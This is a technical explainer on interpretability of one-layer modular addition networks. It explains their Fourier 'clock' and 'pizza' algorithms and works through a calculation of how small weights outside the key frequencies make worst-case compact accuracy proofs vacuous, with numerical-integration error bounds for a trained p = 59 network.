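# How weights outside the main Fourier frequencies loosen accuracy proofs for modular addition networks

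## Modular addition networks, their Fourier structure and proofs of accuracy

A modular addition network is a small neural network that takes two whole numbers, a and b, and outputs the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p. With p = 59, the inputs 40 and 30 should give 11. Researchers who study how trained networks work often use this task because training usually produces a solution that a person can read from the weights. The network represents each number with a few sine and cosine waves and adds the numbers by combining the waves.

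A readable solution should make it easier to prove things about the network. Someone who knows that the weights are waves can check a few properties of the waves and conclude that the network adds correctly, without running it on every pair (a, b). But learned weights match the waves only approximately. The difference, here called the leftover, is often small and hardly affects the network's answers. It matters much more in a proof, because the prover must either describe it or allow for the most damaging values it could take. Allowing for those values can make the proven accuracy much lower than the network's actual accuracy.

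### The task and the network

Modular addition works like a clock with p hours. The numbers 0 to p − 1 sit on a circle, and adding b moves the hand b steps round. Most studies use a prime p, such as 59 or 113. There are p² possible input pairs, or 3,481 for p = 59. For each pair, the network assigns a score, called a logit, to every possible answer c and predicts the answer with the highest logit. The margin is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong answers, so the network is right exactly when the margin is positive.

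Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained a version that is especially easy to analyse, and Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, took it over. It is a one-layer transformer, the architecture behind language models, with most of the transformer removed. An ordinary transformer computes attention weights, which determine how much each input contributes to the next step. In this version the attention is constant at ½, so the network just averages what it receives from a and b. Three parts remain:

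- an embedding, which is a table with one learned vector for each number;
- a layer of 512 neurons, each applying the ReLU function, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero;
- an output layer, which converts the neurons' activations into 59 logits.

Yip and colleagues trained the network on 80% of the pairs, long enough for it to answer all 3,481 correctly. They repeated the training with other random seeds to get 151 networks in total.

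Everything before the ReLU is linear, so one can multiply the matrices together and keep just two lists of 59 numbers for each neuron. Write uᵢ(a) for the weight with which the number a enters neuron i, and vᵢ(c) for the weight from neuron i to the answer c. Then

logit(a, b, c) ≈ Σᵢ vᵢ(c) · ReLU(½uᵢ(a) + ½uᵢ(b)).

The formula is approximate because it drops a few small terms, mainly a connection that bypasses the neurons. In most of the 151 networks, that connection accounts for less than 3% of the variance of the logits. A complete proof would also have to bound the dropped terms. The formula keeps 2 × 512 × 59 = 60,416 numbers, and the Fourier structure is a pattern in them.

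### Waves on p points

The input weights of one neuron form a list of p numbers, one for each point of the circle. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites this list as a sum of waves. For every whole number k from 1 to (p − 1)/2, there is a cosine wave cos(2πka/p) and a sine wave sin(2πka/p), each completing k cycles as a goes once round the circle. Including a constant list gives 1 + 2 × (p − 1)/2 = p waves. These are perpendicular as vectors, so every list of p numbers equals exactly one combination of them. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine the cosine and sine at each frequency into a single cosine, α cos(2πka/p + φ), where α is the amplitude and φ is the phase, or how far the wave is shifted along the circle.

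Because the Fourier basis is complete, every list of weights has an exact Fourier expansion, even a list of random numbers, so no weight is literally "non-Fourier". Trained networks differ from random ones in how concentrated their weights are on a few frequencies. This concentration can be measured by the share of a list's variance that each frequency k explains. To compute that share, one subtracts the mean from the list, projects the result onto the two waves of frequency k, and divides the squared length of the projection by the squared length of the mean-subtracted list. A pure wave has a share of 1 at its own frequency. A list with only one nonzero entry is as unconcentrated as possible, with a share of 2/(p − 1) at every frequency, or 3.4% each for p = 59.

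A key frequency is one of the few values of k whose waves make up most of the learned weights. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a 113-number network whose key frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, out of 56 possible ones. The main network of Yip and colleagues has 12, 18, 21 and 22, out of 29. Other seeds give different sets, generally of three to five frequencies, and no value appears much more often than the others. A prover therefore has to read the key frequencies off each network's weights.

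### The clock and the pizza

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied had ordinary, learned attention. They found that it places each number on a circle, once for each key frequency, and adds the angles. With w = 2πk/p, the identity cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and its counterpart for the sine turn the waves of a and b into waves of a + b. The output layer then compares these with the waves of each candidate answer c. This is now known as the clock algorithm, and its logits are

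clock: logit(a, b, c) = Σₖ Aₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where the sum runs over the key frequencies and Aₖ is the strength of each. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. One frequency alone would separate that answer very poorly, since for p = 59 the closest wrong answers still get cos(2π/59) ≈ 0.994. But each frequency has different near misses, so a sum over several of them opens a gap. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, derived that a number of frequencies proportional to log p is enough for a sound margin. The count of frequencies in their trained networks grew at about that rate.

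The clock needs products of a's waves with b's waves, and attention can supply them. Constant attention can't. Zhong and colleagues found that their constant-attention network goes another way and works with the midpoint of the two points on the circle. Averaging the cosines gives

½cos(wa) + ½cos(wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2),

and the sines behave in the same way. The direction of the midpoint therefore encodes half the angle of a + b, and the neurons have to double it. The researchers called this the pizza algorithm, because the midpoints for one answer fall into a pair of opposite slices of the disc. Its logits are

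pizza: logit(a, b, c) = Σₖ Aₖ |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The additional factor nearly eliminates the signal at a frequency when a and b lie almost opposite each other on that frequency's circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. Using several frequencies compensates for this, because different pairs are opposite on different circles. The constant-attention network of Zhong and colleagues was right on 32.8% of pairs with only one circle left in its embedding, and on 91.4% with three. Their comparison network, which used the clock algorithm, reached 100% with three.

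To tell the two algorithms apart, Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time and fitted both formulas to the logits. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. That 75% should not count as partial support for the clock, because the formulas overlap heavily. *Grokking Can Be Steered*, a 2026 paper on how the learning rule affects the solution, reports that the waves of either formula explain 0.81 of the variance of artificial logits built from the other. However, Yip and colleagues found that the complete logits of a constant-attention network fit the clock formula better (an R² of 0.98 against 0.86), because a small part of the weights, at twice each neuron's main frequency, compensates where the pizza algorithm is weak.

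Fourier structure shortens a proof by reducing the number of distinct margins to check, and the network's formula determines how many remain. Under the clock formula, the margin is the same for every input pair, so one case covers them all. Under the pizza formula, it depends only on the difference a − b, which leaves at most 59 cases instead of 3,481. The thinnest margins there belong to pairs whose inputs lie nearly opposite each other at several key frequencies, so these are the first pairs a proof fails to cover as its error bounds loosen.

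### Three kinds of leftover

Both formulas describe an idealised network. To see what has to hold for a real one to match, take a neuron of frequency k whose input weights are cos(wa + φ) and whose output weights are cos(wc + ψ). He and colleagues worked out its contribution for neurons that square their input instead of applying ReLU. (The swap is fairly harmless: their ReLU-trained network kept 100% accuracy when they made it at test time.) If ψ = 2φ, the contribution to the logit of c is proportional to cos²(w(a − b)/2) times

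cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ).

Only the term cos(w(a + b − c)) helps identify the correct answer. The other two depend on the neuron's phase and cancel in the sum over neurons if the phases are evenly spread around the circle. With ReLU the algebra is less tidy, but the same conditions produce the same signal. Yip and colleagues explain this as numerical integration over the phase.

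In the ideal case, each neuron must use a single frequency, its output phase must be twice its input phase, and the phases within a frequency must be evenly spaced. Trained networks deviate somewhat from all three conditions.

#### Weight at other frequencies

In the main network of Yip and colleagues, one frequency explains over 96% of the variance of the input for most neurons, and over 98% of the variance of the output weights. Across the 151 seeds, one frequency explains over 90% of the input variance for most neurons. Variance scales with the square of amplitude, so even a remainder with 4% of the variance is about a fifth as large as the wave at the main frequency.

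Nanda and colleagues reported a much smaller remainder, under 0.55% of the norm, after fitting their network's map from neurons to logits with waves of the five key frequencies. The two results measure different things, because the 0.55% counts only weight outside all five key frequencies, whereas the figures for p = 59 also count weight at key frequencies other than the neuron's own. The older network's individual neurons look less close to single-frequency, since one frequency explained over 85% of the variance of the activations in only 433 of its 512 neurons.

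More recently, McCracken and colleagues found that secondary frequencies faded as networks got wider, and that a single sine fitted the neurons' inputs better. They trained 500 networks for each combination of three architectures and four widths, from 512 to about 16,000 neurons, all for p = 59. In many of their training settings, they could replace the first-layer neurons with pure sines and keep 100% accuracy. With p = 23 and 512 neurons, He and colleagues saw one dominant frequency in every neuron, and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same for a generalised form of the task.

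Trained weights are not always close to a cosine. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained ReLU networks for p = 97 whose input weights resemble square waves more than cosines, so a single cosine leaves a good deal of them unexplained. Training also doesn't have to end in a single frequency. In *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, Memana (2026) proved that a lone ReLU neuron can, with positive probability over random starting weights, switch off during training and freeze in a state that mixes frequencies. In the simplest instance, its weights have the spike's spectrum, with a share of 2/(p − 1) at every frequency. One neuron cannot solve the task, so the result is little evidence of what a wide network will typically do. But it does mean that a prover can't assume a single frequency and has to measure what lies outside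 it in the network at hand.

#### Output phases that are not twice the input phases

If a neuron's output phase is 2φ + δ instead of 2φ, its useful term becomes cos(w(a + b − c) − δ), which peaks away from the correct answer. Neighbouring answers on a circle of 59 points are about 0.107 radians apart, so a mismatch of 0.054 radians is enough to make that term largest at a wrong answer. The overall error stays limited because different neurons' peaks shift in different directions.

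In the main network of Yip and colleagues, the line ψ = 2φ fits the phases of the frequency-12 neurons with an R² above 0.99. They also added up the absolute values of the mismatches, weighting each neuron by its part in the sum. The total was 0.14 for frequency 12 and 0.06 to 0.07 for the other three frequencies, compared with an average signal size of 0.85. Errors that would cancel each other still add to this total.

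Networks trained from other seeds are less regular. In 100 of the 151 networks, each neuron's main frequency was the same at input and output (setting aside neurons dominated by the constant term), and in 78 of those 100 the R² was above 0.9 for all key frequencies. A proof that relies on doubled phases therefore fits many of these networks well, but not all.

#### Phases that are unevenly spaced

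For frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases in the main network have a mean of 0.054 radians and a standard deviation of 0.049. If the phases were evenly spaced, the standard deviation would be zero. If they were placed at random on the circle, it would be about equal to the mean. The phases cover the whole circle, and Yip and colleagues call them roughly uniform, but by this measure they are only slightly more regular than random draws. He and colleagues also model the phases in their own network as random draws. In 54 of the 100 regular seeds, the standard deviation was below the mean.

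Uneven spacing keeps the unwanted terms from cancelling completely, even if every neuron is a perfect wave with an exactly doubled phase. This matters for proofs because removing stray weight doesn't fix it.

### Compact proofs and vacuous bounds

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes how to use an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound b on its accuracy over all inputs. The proof consists of a program that computes b from the weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, the program never returns more than the true accuracy. The argument is short compared with the weights, so the length of the proof is essentially the length of the program's run. A proof is compact if this run takes less computation than trying every input.

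Gross and colleagues judge such proofs by the computation they require and by their tightness. They measure computation by the number of arithmetic operations and how fast that number grows for larger networks and inputs. Tightness is the proved bound b divided by the true accuracy.

Accuracy proofs range between two extremes. At one extreme, brute force runs the network on every pair of inputs and returns the exact accuracy, so the bound is perfectly tight. For p = 59, this takes about 105 million multiplications (3,481 pairs × 512 neurons × 59 answers), which a modern computer can do easily, so nobody needs a compact proof to find out whether this particular network can add. The small case serves as a test of the method, since enumeration becomes infeasible once the inputs are long sequences. At the other extreme, a program can ignore the weights and return zero. The resulting bound, that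 accuracy is at least 0%, needs no computation but is called vacuous because it is true of every network. Yip and colleagues aimed for proofs between these extremes, with a number of steps proportional to the number of weights. For p = 59, that means tens of thousands of steps instead of a hundred million.

The prover computes with an idealised network that keeps only the main Fourier frequencies, then bounds the effect of the weights outside them. Suppose the prover can show that these weights change no logit by more than ε. In the worst case they lower the correct logit by ε and raise the highest wrong logit by ε. The real network is therefore certain to be right on every input pair where the idealised network's correct logit exceeds its highest wrong logit by more than 2ε. The proved accuracy is the share of pairs that meet this condition. If none do, the bound is 0%, even for a network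 that never makes a mistake.

This is much harsher than ablation, the usual way of testing an explanation, in which researchers delete whatever the explanation doesn't cover and see whether performance suffers. When Nanda and colleagues removed all components outside the key frequencies from their network's logits, the loss, a measure of error, fell by 70%, so the leftover components had been slightly hurting performance. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation", in which the prover sets the unexplained parts to the values that hurt performance most. The ablation of the 113-number network shows that its actual leftover is harmless, but a prover who knows only the leftover's size has to account for every possible leftover of that size.

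The allowance also tends to grow from layer to layer. An error in the input weights passes through the ReLU and combines with errors in the output weights, and a prover who doesn't know how these errors interact must assume the worst case. Gross and colleagues found that such errors can build up until the bound is vacuous, even when the measured noise in each part is small.

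## A calculated example: how a 4% leftover defeats a proof for p = 59

For most neurons in the main network of Yip and colleagues, one wave explains at least 96% of the variance of the input. A proof that assumes the worst about the other 4% may still guarantee no accuracy above 0%. The network is small enough to show this by hand. The arithmetic below is original, not a published proof. It uses an idealised network with the same key frequencies (12, 18, 21 and 22), all at equal strength, plus a leftover of a chosen size.

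### Thirty classes of input pairs

With every strength set to 1, the pizza logits are

logit(a, b, c) = Σₖ gₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59), where gₖ = |cos(πk(a − b)/59)|.

The inputs matter only through a − b, which sets the four shrinking factors gₖ, and through a + b − c, which measures how far the candidate answer c is from the correct one. Swapping a and b changes neither the factors nor this distance, so the 3,481 input pairs fall into 30 classes. One class contains the 59 pairs with a = b. Each of the other 29 contains the 118 pairs whose difference is ±d mod 59, for one value of d from 1 to 29.

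Within a class, a wrong answer that is d too high gets the same logit as one that is d too low, so each class has 29 margins to check, for a total of 870 comparisons. Comparing the correct answer with every wrong answer for every pair would take 201,898 comparisons.

The leftover breaks this reduction because it depends on a and b separately. Each neuron has its own list of 59 leftover values, one for each input number. The pairs (3, 3) and (40, 40) are in the same class, but a neuron's leftover at 40 can't be worked out from its leftover at 3. The prover can return to brute force and check all 3,481 pairs, or find the size r of the largest leftover in any list and allow for it in every pair. Finding r takes one pass through the 512 × 59 = 30,208 input weights. This second option keeps the 30 classes, but every margin must be large enough to cover the same worst-case allowance.

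### The margins without a leftover

A wrong answer that is off by d loses to the correct one by

margin = Σₖ gₖ (1 − cos(2πkd/59)) = 2 Σₖ gₖ sₖ², where sₖ = |sin(πkd/59)|.

When a = b, all four factors gₖ equal 1. The closest wrong answer is then at d = 19, with a margin of about 2.11, and the next closest is at d = 3, with 2.26. These are good margins for four frequencies. For logits without the shrinking factor, a theorem by McCracken and colleagues guarantees that four randomly drawn frequencies give a margin above 0.60 with probability at least one half when p = 59.

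The thinnest margin in any of the 30 classes is about 0.34. It occurs when a − b = ±4, for the wrong answer at d = 20. Each frequency contributes to it as follows:

| Frequency k | Contribution if a = b | Shrinking factor gₖ if a − b = ±4 | Contribution if a − b = ±4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| 18 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| 21 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 22 | 1.96 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
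| Total | 2.52 | | 0.34 |

When a = b, frequency 22 contributes most to ruling out this wrong answer. But when a and b differ by 4, they lie 29/59 of a turn apart on that frequency's circle, almost exactly opposite, so its signal almost vanishes. The other three frequencies all give the wrong answer a fairly high score.

Zhong and colleagues saw the same weakness in a trained network. When they reduced its embedding to a single circle, its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. The idealised network in the example still gets every pair right with all four frequencies. Its margins are smallest for differences of ±4, followed by ±12 and ±27, where they are about 0.44.

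### From explained variance to an error in the logits

Now suppose a neuron of frequency k has input weights cos(2πka/59 + φ) + e(a), where the leftover e(a) is always between −r and r. Its output weights are exactly cos(2πkc/59 + 2φ), and the phases φ cover the circle so densely that we can replace the sum over neurons with an integral. We can derive the effect on one frequency's logit in four steps.

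1. The neuron receives the average of its weights for a and b. The average of two leftovers is at most r, so its input shifts by at most r.
2. ReLU never enlarges a difference between two inputs, so the neuron's activation also shifts by at most r.
3. The output weight multiplies this shift. In the worst case every neuron's shift has the sign that does the most harm, and the total over all phases is r ∫ |cos(2πkc/59 + 2φ)| dφ = 4r.
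4. The ideal signal, by an integral identity that Yip and colleagues derived, is gₖ · (2/3) cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59). Its amplitude is therefore 2/3 at best.

The explained variance gives a lower bound on r. A cosine of amplitude 1 has a variance of ½, so a leftover that makes up a share x of the total variance has a root-mean-square size of √(x / (2(1 − x))), which is 0.144 for x = 4%. The largest value in a list is at least as big as its root mean square, so 0.144 is the smallest, and most favourable, r consistent with "96% explained". The actual r is close to this only if the leftover has about the same size at every input. If the same variance were concentrated on one input number, r would be about 1.1, which is more than the amplitude of the cosine.

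Even on the favourable reading, the leftover can shift each frequency's logit by 4 × 0.144 ≈ 0.58, which is 87% of the ideal amplitude of 0.67. At frequency 22, when a − b = ±4, gₖ shrinks the signal to about 0.018, but the proof must still allow for a shift of 0.58, about thirty times as large.

### How much leftover the proof can tolerate

The simplest test is whether the ideal margin exceeds twice the possible error in a logit. With four frequencies that error is 16r, so the margin must exceed 32r. In the units of the integral, the margin for a = b is 2/3 × 2.11 ≈ 1.41. The test succeeds only for r below 0.044, which corresponds to 0.39% of the variance.

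A prover can do better than this by noticing that the same neurons feed both logits. A shift in an activation that lowers the correct answer's logit often lowers the wrong answer's logit too. What counts is the difference between a neuron's two output weights. For answers that lie d apart, that difference is a wave in the phase with amplitude 2sₖ, so the leftover can reduce the margin by at most 8r·sₖ at each frequency. The ideal margin at that frequency is (4/3)gₖsₖ². Summing over the frequencies and dividing by 4/3 gives the condition for a proof:

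Σₖ gₖ sₖ² > 6r Σₖ sₖ for every d from 1 to 29.

(Proofs about group-multiplication networks bound the distance to an idealised network in a more general way.)

For a = b, the condition holds up to r ≈ 0.090, or 1.6% of the variance. For a − b = ±4, it holds only up to r ≈ 0.015, or about 0.05%. With the same network weights, the condition allows about 35 times as much leftover variance when a = b.

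Running the condition through all 30 classes gives the accuracy that the proof would guarantee for different leftovers:

| Leftover's share of the variance | r | Pairs proved correct | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 0.014 | 3,481 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.022 | 2,891 | 83% |
| 0.2% | 0.032 | 2,419 | 69% |
| 0.4% | 0.045 | 1,593 | 46% |
| 1% | 0.071 | 413 | 12% |
| 4% | 0.144 | 0 | 0% |

The factors gₖ are never larger than 1, so no class can do better than a = b. Once the leftover passes 1.6% of the variance, the proof therefore fails for every pair and the bound is vacuous. This happens even when a wave explains 98% of each neuron's input variance.

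The allowance of 4r is too pessimistic because it counts every neuron. At any moment, about half of the neurons have a negative input, and ReLU sets their activations to zero. A small leftover cannot activate them unless their input is already close to zero. If the prover counts only the active neurons and those near the threshold, the worst-case damage falls by nearly half for strong frequencies. The tolerable leftover rises to about 5% of the variance for a = b and to about 0.1% for a − b = ±4. With a 4% leftover, this sharper proof covers only the 59 pairs with a = b, so it guarantees an accuracy of 1.7%, which is not strictly vacuous but is too low to be useful.

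### Why 96% is not enough

Squaring makes the leftover look smaller than it is, but summing over the neurons loosens the bound more. In the ideal network, much of the neurons' contribution to the correct answer cancels. The ideal activations of one frequency would sum to 2 if they all counted in full and with the same sign, but multiplying them by output weights of both signs leaves only 2/3. The proof allows no such cancellation in the leftover, because it assumes that every neuron's error has the most damaging sign. As a result, an error of 0.144 in the weights becomes a possible error of 87% in a logit.

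Explained variance is also an average over inputs, but a proof has to hold for each pair it covers. A small average leftover doesn't guarantee a small leftover for the pairs with a − b = ±4, where the signal is weak.

A 4% leftover doesn't necessarily harm the network, even if it defeats the proof. Nanda and colleagues also replaced the logits of their network for p = 113 with a fitted sum of five cosines, which explained 95% of the variance, and the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Their 95% is for logits and the 4% here is for neuron inputs, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

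A bound of 0% doesn't mean that some leftover of size 0.144 would make the network wrong on every pair. The proof looks for the worst leftover separately for each pair, but a real network has a single list of leftovers for each neuron. The value at a = 3 is used in every pair that contains a 3, and the value that does the most harm to one of them may help another. To make use of this, the prover would have to follow the actual leftovers through many pairs, which is the work that the 30 classes were meant to avoid. If errors in different neurons are unrelated, most of them cancel, so another option is to stop bounding the worst case. Gross and colleagues suggested that future work might replace worst-case bounds with heuristic guarantees for the typical case.

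### Where trained networks differ from the example

Some simplifications make the example too optimistic. It assumes perfect output weights, but in the main network of Yip and colleagues, the main wave explains just over 98% of the output weights' variance for most neurons. By the same arithmetic, a 2% leftover in the output weights could shift each frequency's logit by a further 0.20 when a = b, or 30% of the ideal amplitude. The example also leaves out the neurons' bias terms and the connection that bypasses the neurons.

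Assuming dense phases also makes the proof easier. With a limited number of neurons, a network can give wrong answers even when its waves are perfect. Swaroop built ReLU networks for p = 97 directly from exact cosines, with random input phases and correctly matched output phases. These networks had no stray weight, but with 128 neurons they averaged only 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 98% with 256 neurons and to 99.99% with 512. Swaroop spread the neurons over all the frequencies, so these figures don't apply to a network with four key frequencies.

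The equal strengths could help or hurt, depending on the class. The strengths that Yip and colleagues fitted to their network's logits include 15.1 for one key frequency and 11.2 for another. Extra weight on frequency 22 would do almost nothing for a − b = ±4, but extra weight on 12 or 18 would help. Equal strengths are plausible, though. In the p = 23 network of He and colleagues, which uses all 11 frequencies, the amplitudes are nearly the same across neurons. When they trained on only three quarters of the pairs, weight decay, a penalty on large weights, pruned the weaker frequencies from each neuron as the network began to generalise. Longer training with weight decay may therefore bring the leftovers closer to the small size that the proof needs.

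The shrinking factor is the main cause of the low tolerance at a − b = ±4. It arises because this design uses the same embedding for a and b, which gives both numbers the same phase in each neuron. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) analyses a ReLU network with separate input weights for a and b. If the two phases are independent, a neuron's expected contribution to an answer is 4/(3π²) · cos(2πk(c − a − b)/p). This doesn't depend on a − b, so all 3,481 pairs form a single class. Repeating the tolerance calculation for that design with the same four frequencies gives a limit of about 0.7% of the variance for every pair, so the proven accuracy would drop from 100% to 0% at that point. This limit is lower than the shared design's limit for a = b but much higher than its limit for a − b = ±4.

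Trained networks of this kind exist too. *Grokking Can Be Steered* trained networks for p = 31 and measured how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. The ratio was between 0.976 and 0.990 for every network, so a − b explained very little of the variation. The pizza network of Zhong and colleagues had a ratio of 0.17.

Finally, the example allows the leftover to be anything of size r, although Swaroop's square waves and the doubled frequencies in the network of Yip and colleagues both have a clear pattern. The doubled frequencies even help the network, but a proof that uses only r must treat them as a possible source of errors.

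## A trained network for p = 59 bounded by numerical integration

The calculated example assumed that the phases were dense enough for an integral to replace the sum over neurons. In the main network of Yip and colleagues, the sum for frequency 12 has only about 116 terms, the phases are unevenly spaced, and the output phases are not exactly twice the input phases. Yip and colleagues measured the resulting error by brute force, then proved an upper limit on it using only the neurons' phases and strengths. The measured error is 3% to 5% of the average signal, but the proved limit is 48% to 70%.

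The workshop paper *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration* (Yip, Agrawal and Gross, 2024) described the mechanism before the fuller account appeared in December 2024. The accompanying poster illustrated it with a network of 128 neurons, and the fuller account used one with 512. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists the workshop paper but no later version of the fuller account.

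### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Take a neuron of frequency k with input phase φ and output phase 2φ, and write w = 2πk/p as before. The average of its input weights for a and b is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ).

The first factor is the same for every neuron of that frequency, and its absolute value is the shrinking factor gₖ. If it is positive, it simply multiplies the output of the ReLU. If it is negative, the effect is the same as moving φ by half a turn. The output phase then moves by a full turn, which changes nothing, so the total over all phases stays the same. Apart from gₖ and the neuron's strength, its contribution to the logit of c is therefore the height at φ of the curve

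ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ).

The area under this curve over a full turn is (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct answer.

1. Substitute θ = φ + w(a + b)/2 and write D = w(a + b − c). The curve becomes ReLU(cos θ) · cos(2θ − D).
2. Expand cos(2θ − D) into cos 2θ cos D + sin 2θ sin D. The sine term contributes nothing, because ReLU(cos θ) is symmetric about θ = 0 and sin 2θ is antisymmetric.
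3. ReLU(cos θ) equals cos θ between −π/2 and π/2 and is zero elsewhere. The remaining area is cos D · ∫ cos θ cos 2θ dθ over that half-turn. Since cos θ cos 2θ = ½(cos θ + cos 3θ), the integral is ½(2 − 2/3) = 2/3.

A trained network has a finite number of phases φᵢ, so it can only approximate this area. Yip and colleagues treat each neuron as a rectangle whose height is the curve's value at φᵢ. The width is the neuron's strength, which is the product of its input and output amplitudes, rescaled so that all the widths add up to 2π. The sum over neurons is then the total area of the rectangles, which is the usual numerical estimate of an integral. The estimate is good if each neuron's width roughly matches the spacing of the phases around it.

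For the design with separate input weights for a and b, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* proves that if the phases are drawn independently at random, the probability of a correct answer tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows. But this theorem can't certify a network with a particular list of trained phases.

#### Splitting the ReLU

Yip and colleagues also use the identity ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The linear half, x/2, contributes nothing to the integral because cos θ and cos(2θ − D) have different frequencies, so their product integrates to zero over a full turn. The absolute-value half contributes the entire 2/3. An appendix to the paper gives four integrals for the two halves with the results swapped, assigning 2/3 to the linear half and zero to the absolute value, but the surrounding text assigns them correctly.

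An experiment by He and colleagues supports the split. When they replaced the ReLU in their trained p = 23 network with |x| at test time, accuracy stayed at 100%. Replacing it with x reduced accuracy to 4.1%, about the same as guessing among 23 answers.

The main error bounds of Yip and colleagues cover only the absolute-value half and omit its factor of ½, so the signal becomes (4/3) cos D. Its peak is 4/3, and its average absolute value is 4/3 × 2/π ≈ 0.85.

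### One calculation for every a, b and c

To bound the error, Yip and colleagues sort the neurons by phase and lay their rectangles end to end round the circle. Neuron i's rectangle covers the interval from vᵢ₋₁ to vᵢ, but its height is the curve's value at φᵢ, which may lie off-centre or even outside the interval. The error depends on how much the curve can change between φᵢ and the points the rectangle covers.

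The slope of |cos θ| cos(2θ − D) limits that change. Differentiating gives one term of size |sin θ| |cos(2θ − D)| and another of size 2|cos θ| |sin(2θ − D)|. Together they are at most √(sin²θ + 4cos²θ), which never exceeds 2. At a distance x from φᵢ, the curve therefore differs from the rectangle's height by at most 2x. Adding this up over the interval gives the maximum error of one rectangle:

- (vᵢ − φᵢ)² + (φᵢ − vᵢ₋₁)² if φᵢ lies inside the interval;
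- the difference between those two squares, taken as positive, if φᵢ lies outside.

A rectangle of width 0.054 has an error of at most 0.0015 if it is centred on its phase, and at most 0.0108 if its centre is 0.1 radians away. Yip and colleagues print the formulas for phases inside and outside the interval in each other's place. For a phase inside the interval, the printed formula would understate the error, so their published bounds are sound only if the code that computed them uses the correct one.

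Mismatched output phases add a second term. Replacing an output phase ψᵢ by 2φᵢ changes cos(wc + ψᵢ) by at most |ψᵢ − 2φᵢ|. Multiplying each mismatch by the neuron's width and summing the products gives the totals of 0.06 to 0.14 mentioned earlier.

None of these quantities depends on the input. Changing a + b or c shifts one of the two waves around the circle, but the slope is still at most 2. The difference a − b matters only through gₖ, which multiplies both the signal and the error. One sum over the neurons therefore covers all 59³ = 205,379 combinations of a, b and c. Once the prover has the phases and strengths, the number of steps is proportional to the number of neurons.

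Two refinements tighten the bound. The curve is periodic, so the first rectangle can start anywhere on the circle, and Yip and colleagues choose the starting point that gives the smallest total. The absolute-value curve also repeats every half-turn, so they can move every phase into the same half of the circle and use rectangles half as wide. For frequency 12, this second step lowers the integration part of the bound from 0.59 to 0.46.

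### Proved limits and measured errors

The main network was trained for 10,000 passes over the training pairs. The table compares the true error for each key frequency with the proved limit. The last column, which relates the limit to the peak of the signal, is this reference's own calculation.

| Frequency k | True error ÷ average signal | Proved limit | Limit ÷ average signal (0.85) | Limit ÷ peak signal (4/3) |
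|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

The small true errors are good evidence that the neurons carry out something close to numerical integration. The proved bounds are weaker evidence, but they hold for every input and don't require checking each one.

Yip and colleagues repeated the calculation for the 100 of 151 networks with matching input and output frequencies. They excluded the other 51, including 27 with fewer than 10 mismatched neurons out of 512. The 100 networks have 358 key frequencies in total. For 295 of these (82%), the true errors of both ReLU halves were all below 0.1. Among these 295, the median integration bound was 0.40, or 47% of the average signal, and 99% of the bounds were smaller than the average signal.

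Yip and colleagues conclude that their method gives a useful bound whenever a network integrates in this way. The figures support that for most of the networks they trained, but they had already kept only cases with matching frequencies and small true errors. A prover who wants to avoid brute force can't select for small true errors, because that requires knowing them.

### Why the limit is over ten times the error

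The small number of neurons, 116, explains little of the gap. If they had equal strengths and ideally spaced phases, the same slope calculation would give about 0.085 for frequency 12, and the true error would be almost zero. The trained network's integration bound is 0.46, so most of that bound comes from irregular spacing.

Suppose the phases are crowded in one stretch of the circle and sparse in the next. The rectangles, laid end to end, drift away from their phases in the crowded stretch and come back in the sparse one. Each displaced rectangle takes its height from a point slightly to one side. The resulting errors have opposite signs where the curve rises and where it falls, so much of the error cancels. The slope bound counts every error as positive and so misses this cancellation. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to this cancellation and write that they don't know how to compute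 its effect efficiently. They also tried keeping the rectangles centred on their phases and bounding the uneven overlaps between them, but the result was too crude.

He and colleagues measured a sign of this cancellation in their p = 23 network. For the neurons of one frequency, they averaged the cosines and sines of φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ. All the averages were close to zero, as they would be for evenly spread phases. However, the gaps between phases can still vary a lot when these averages are small.

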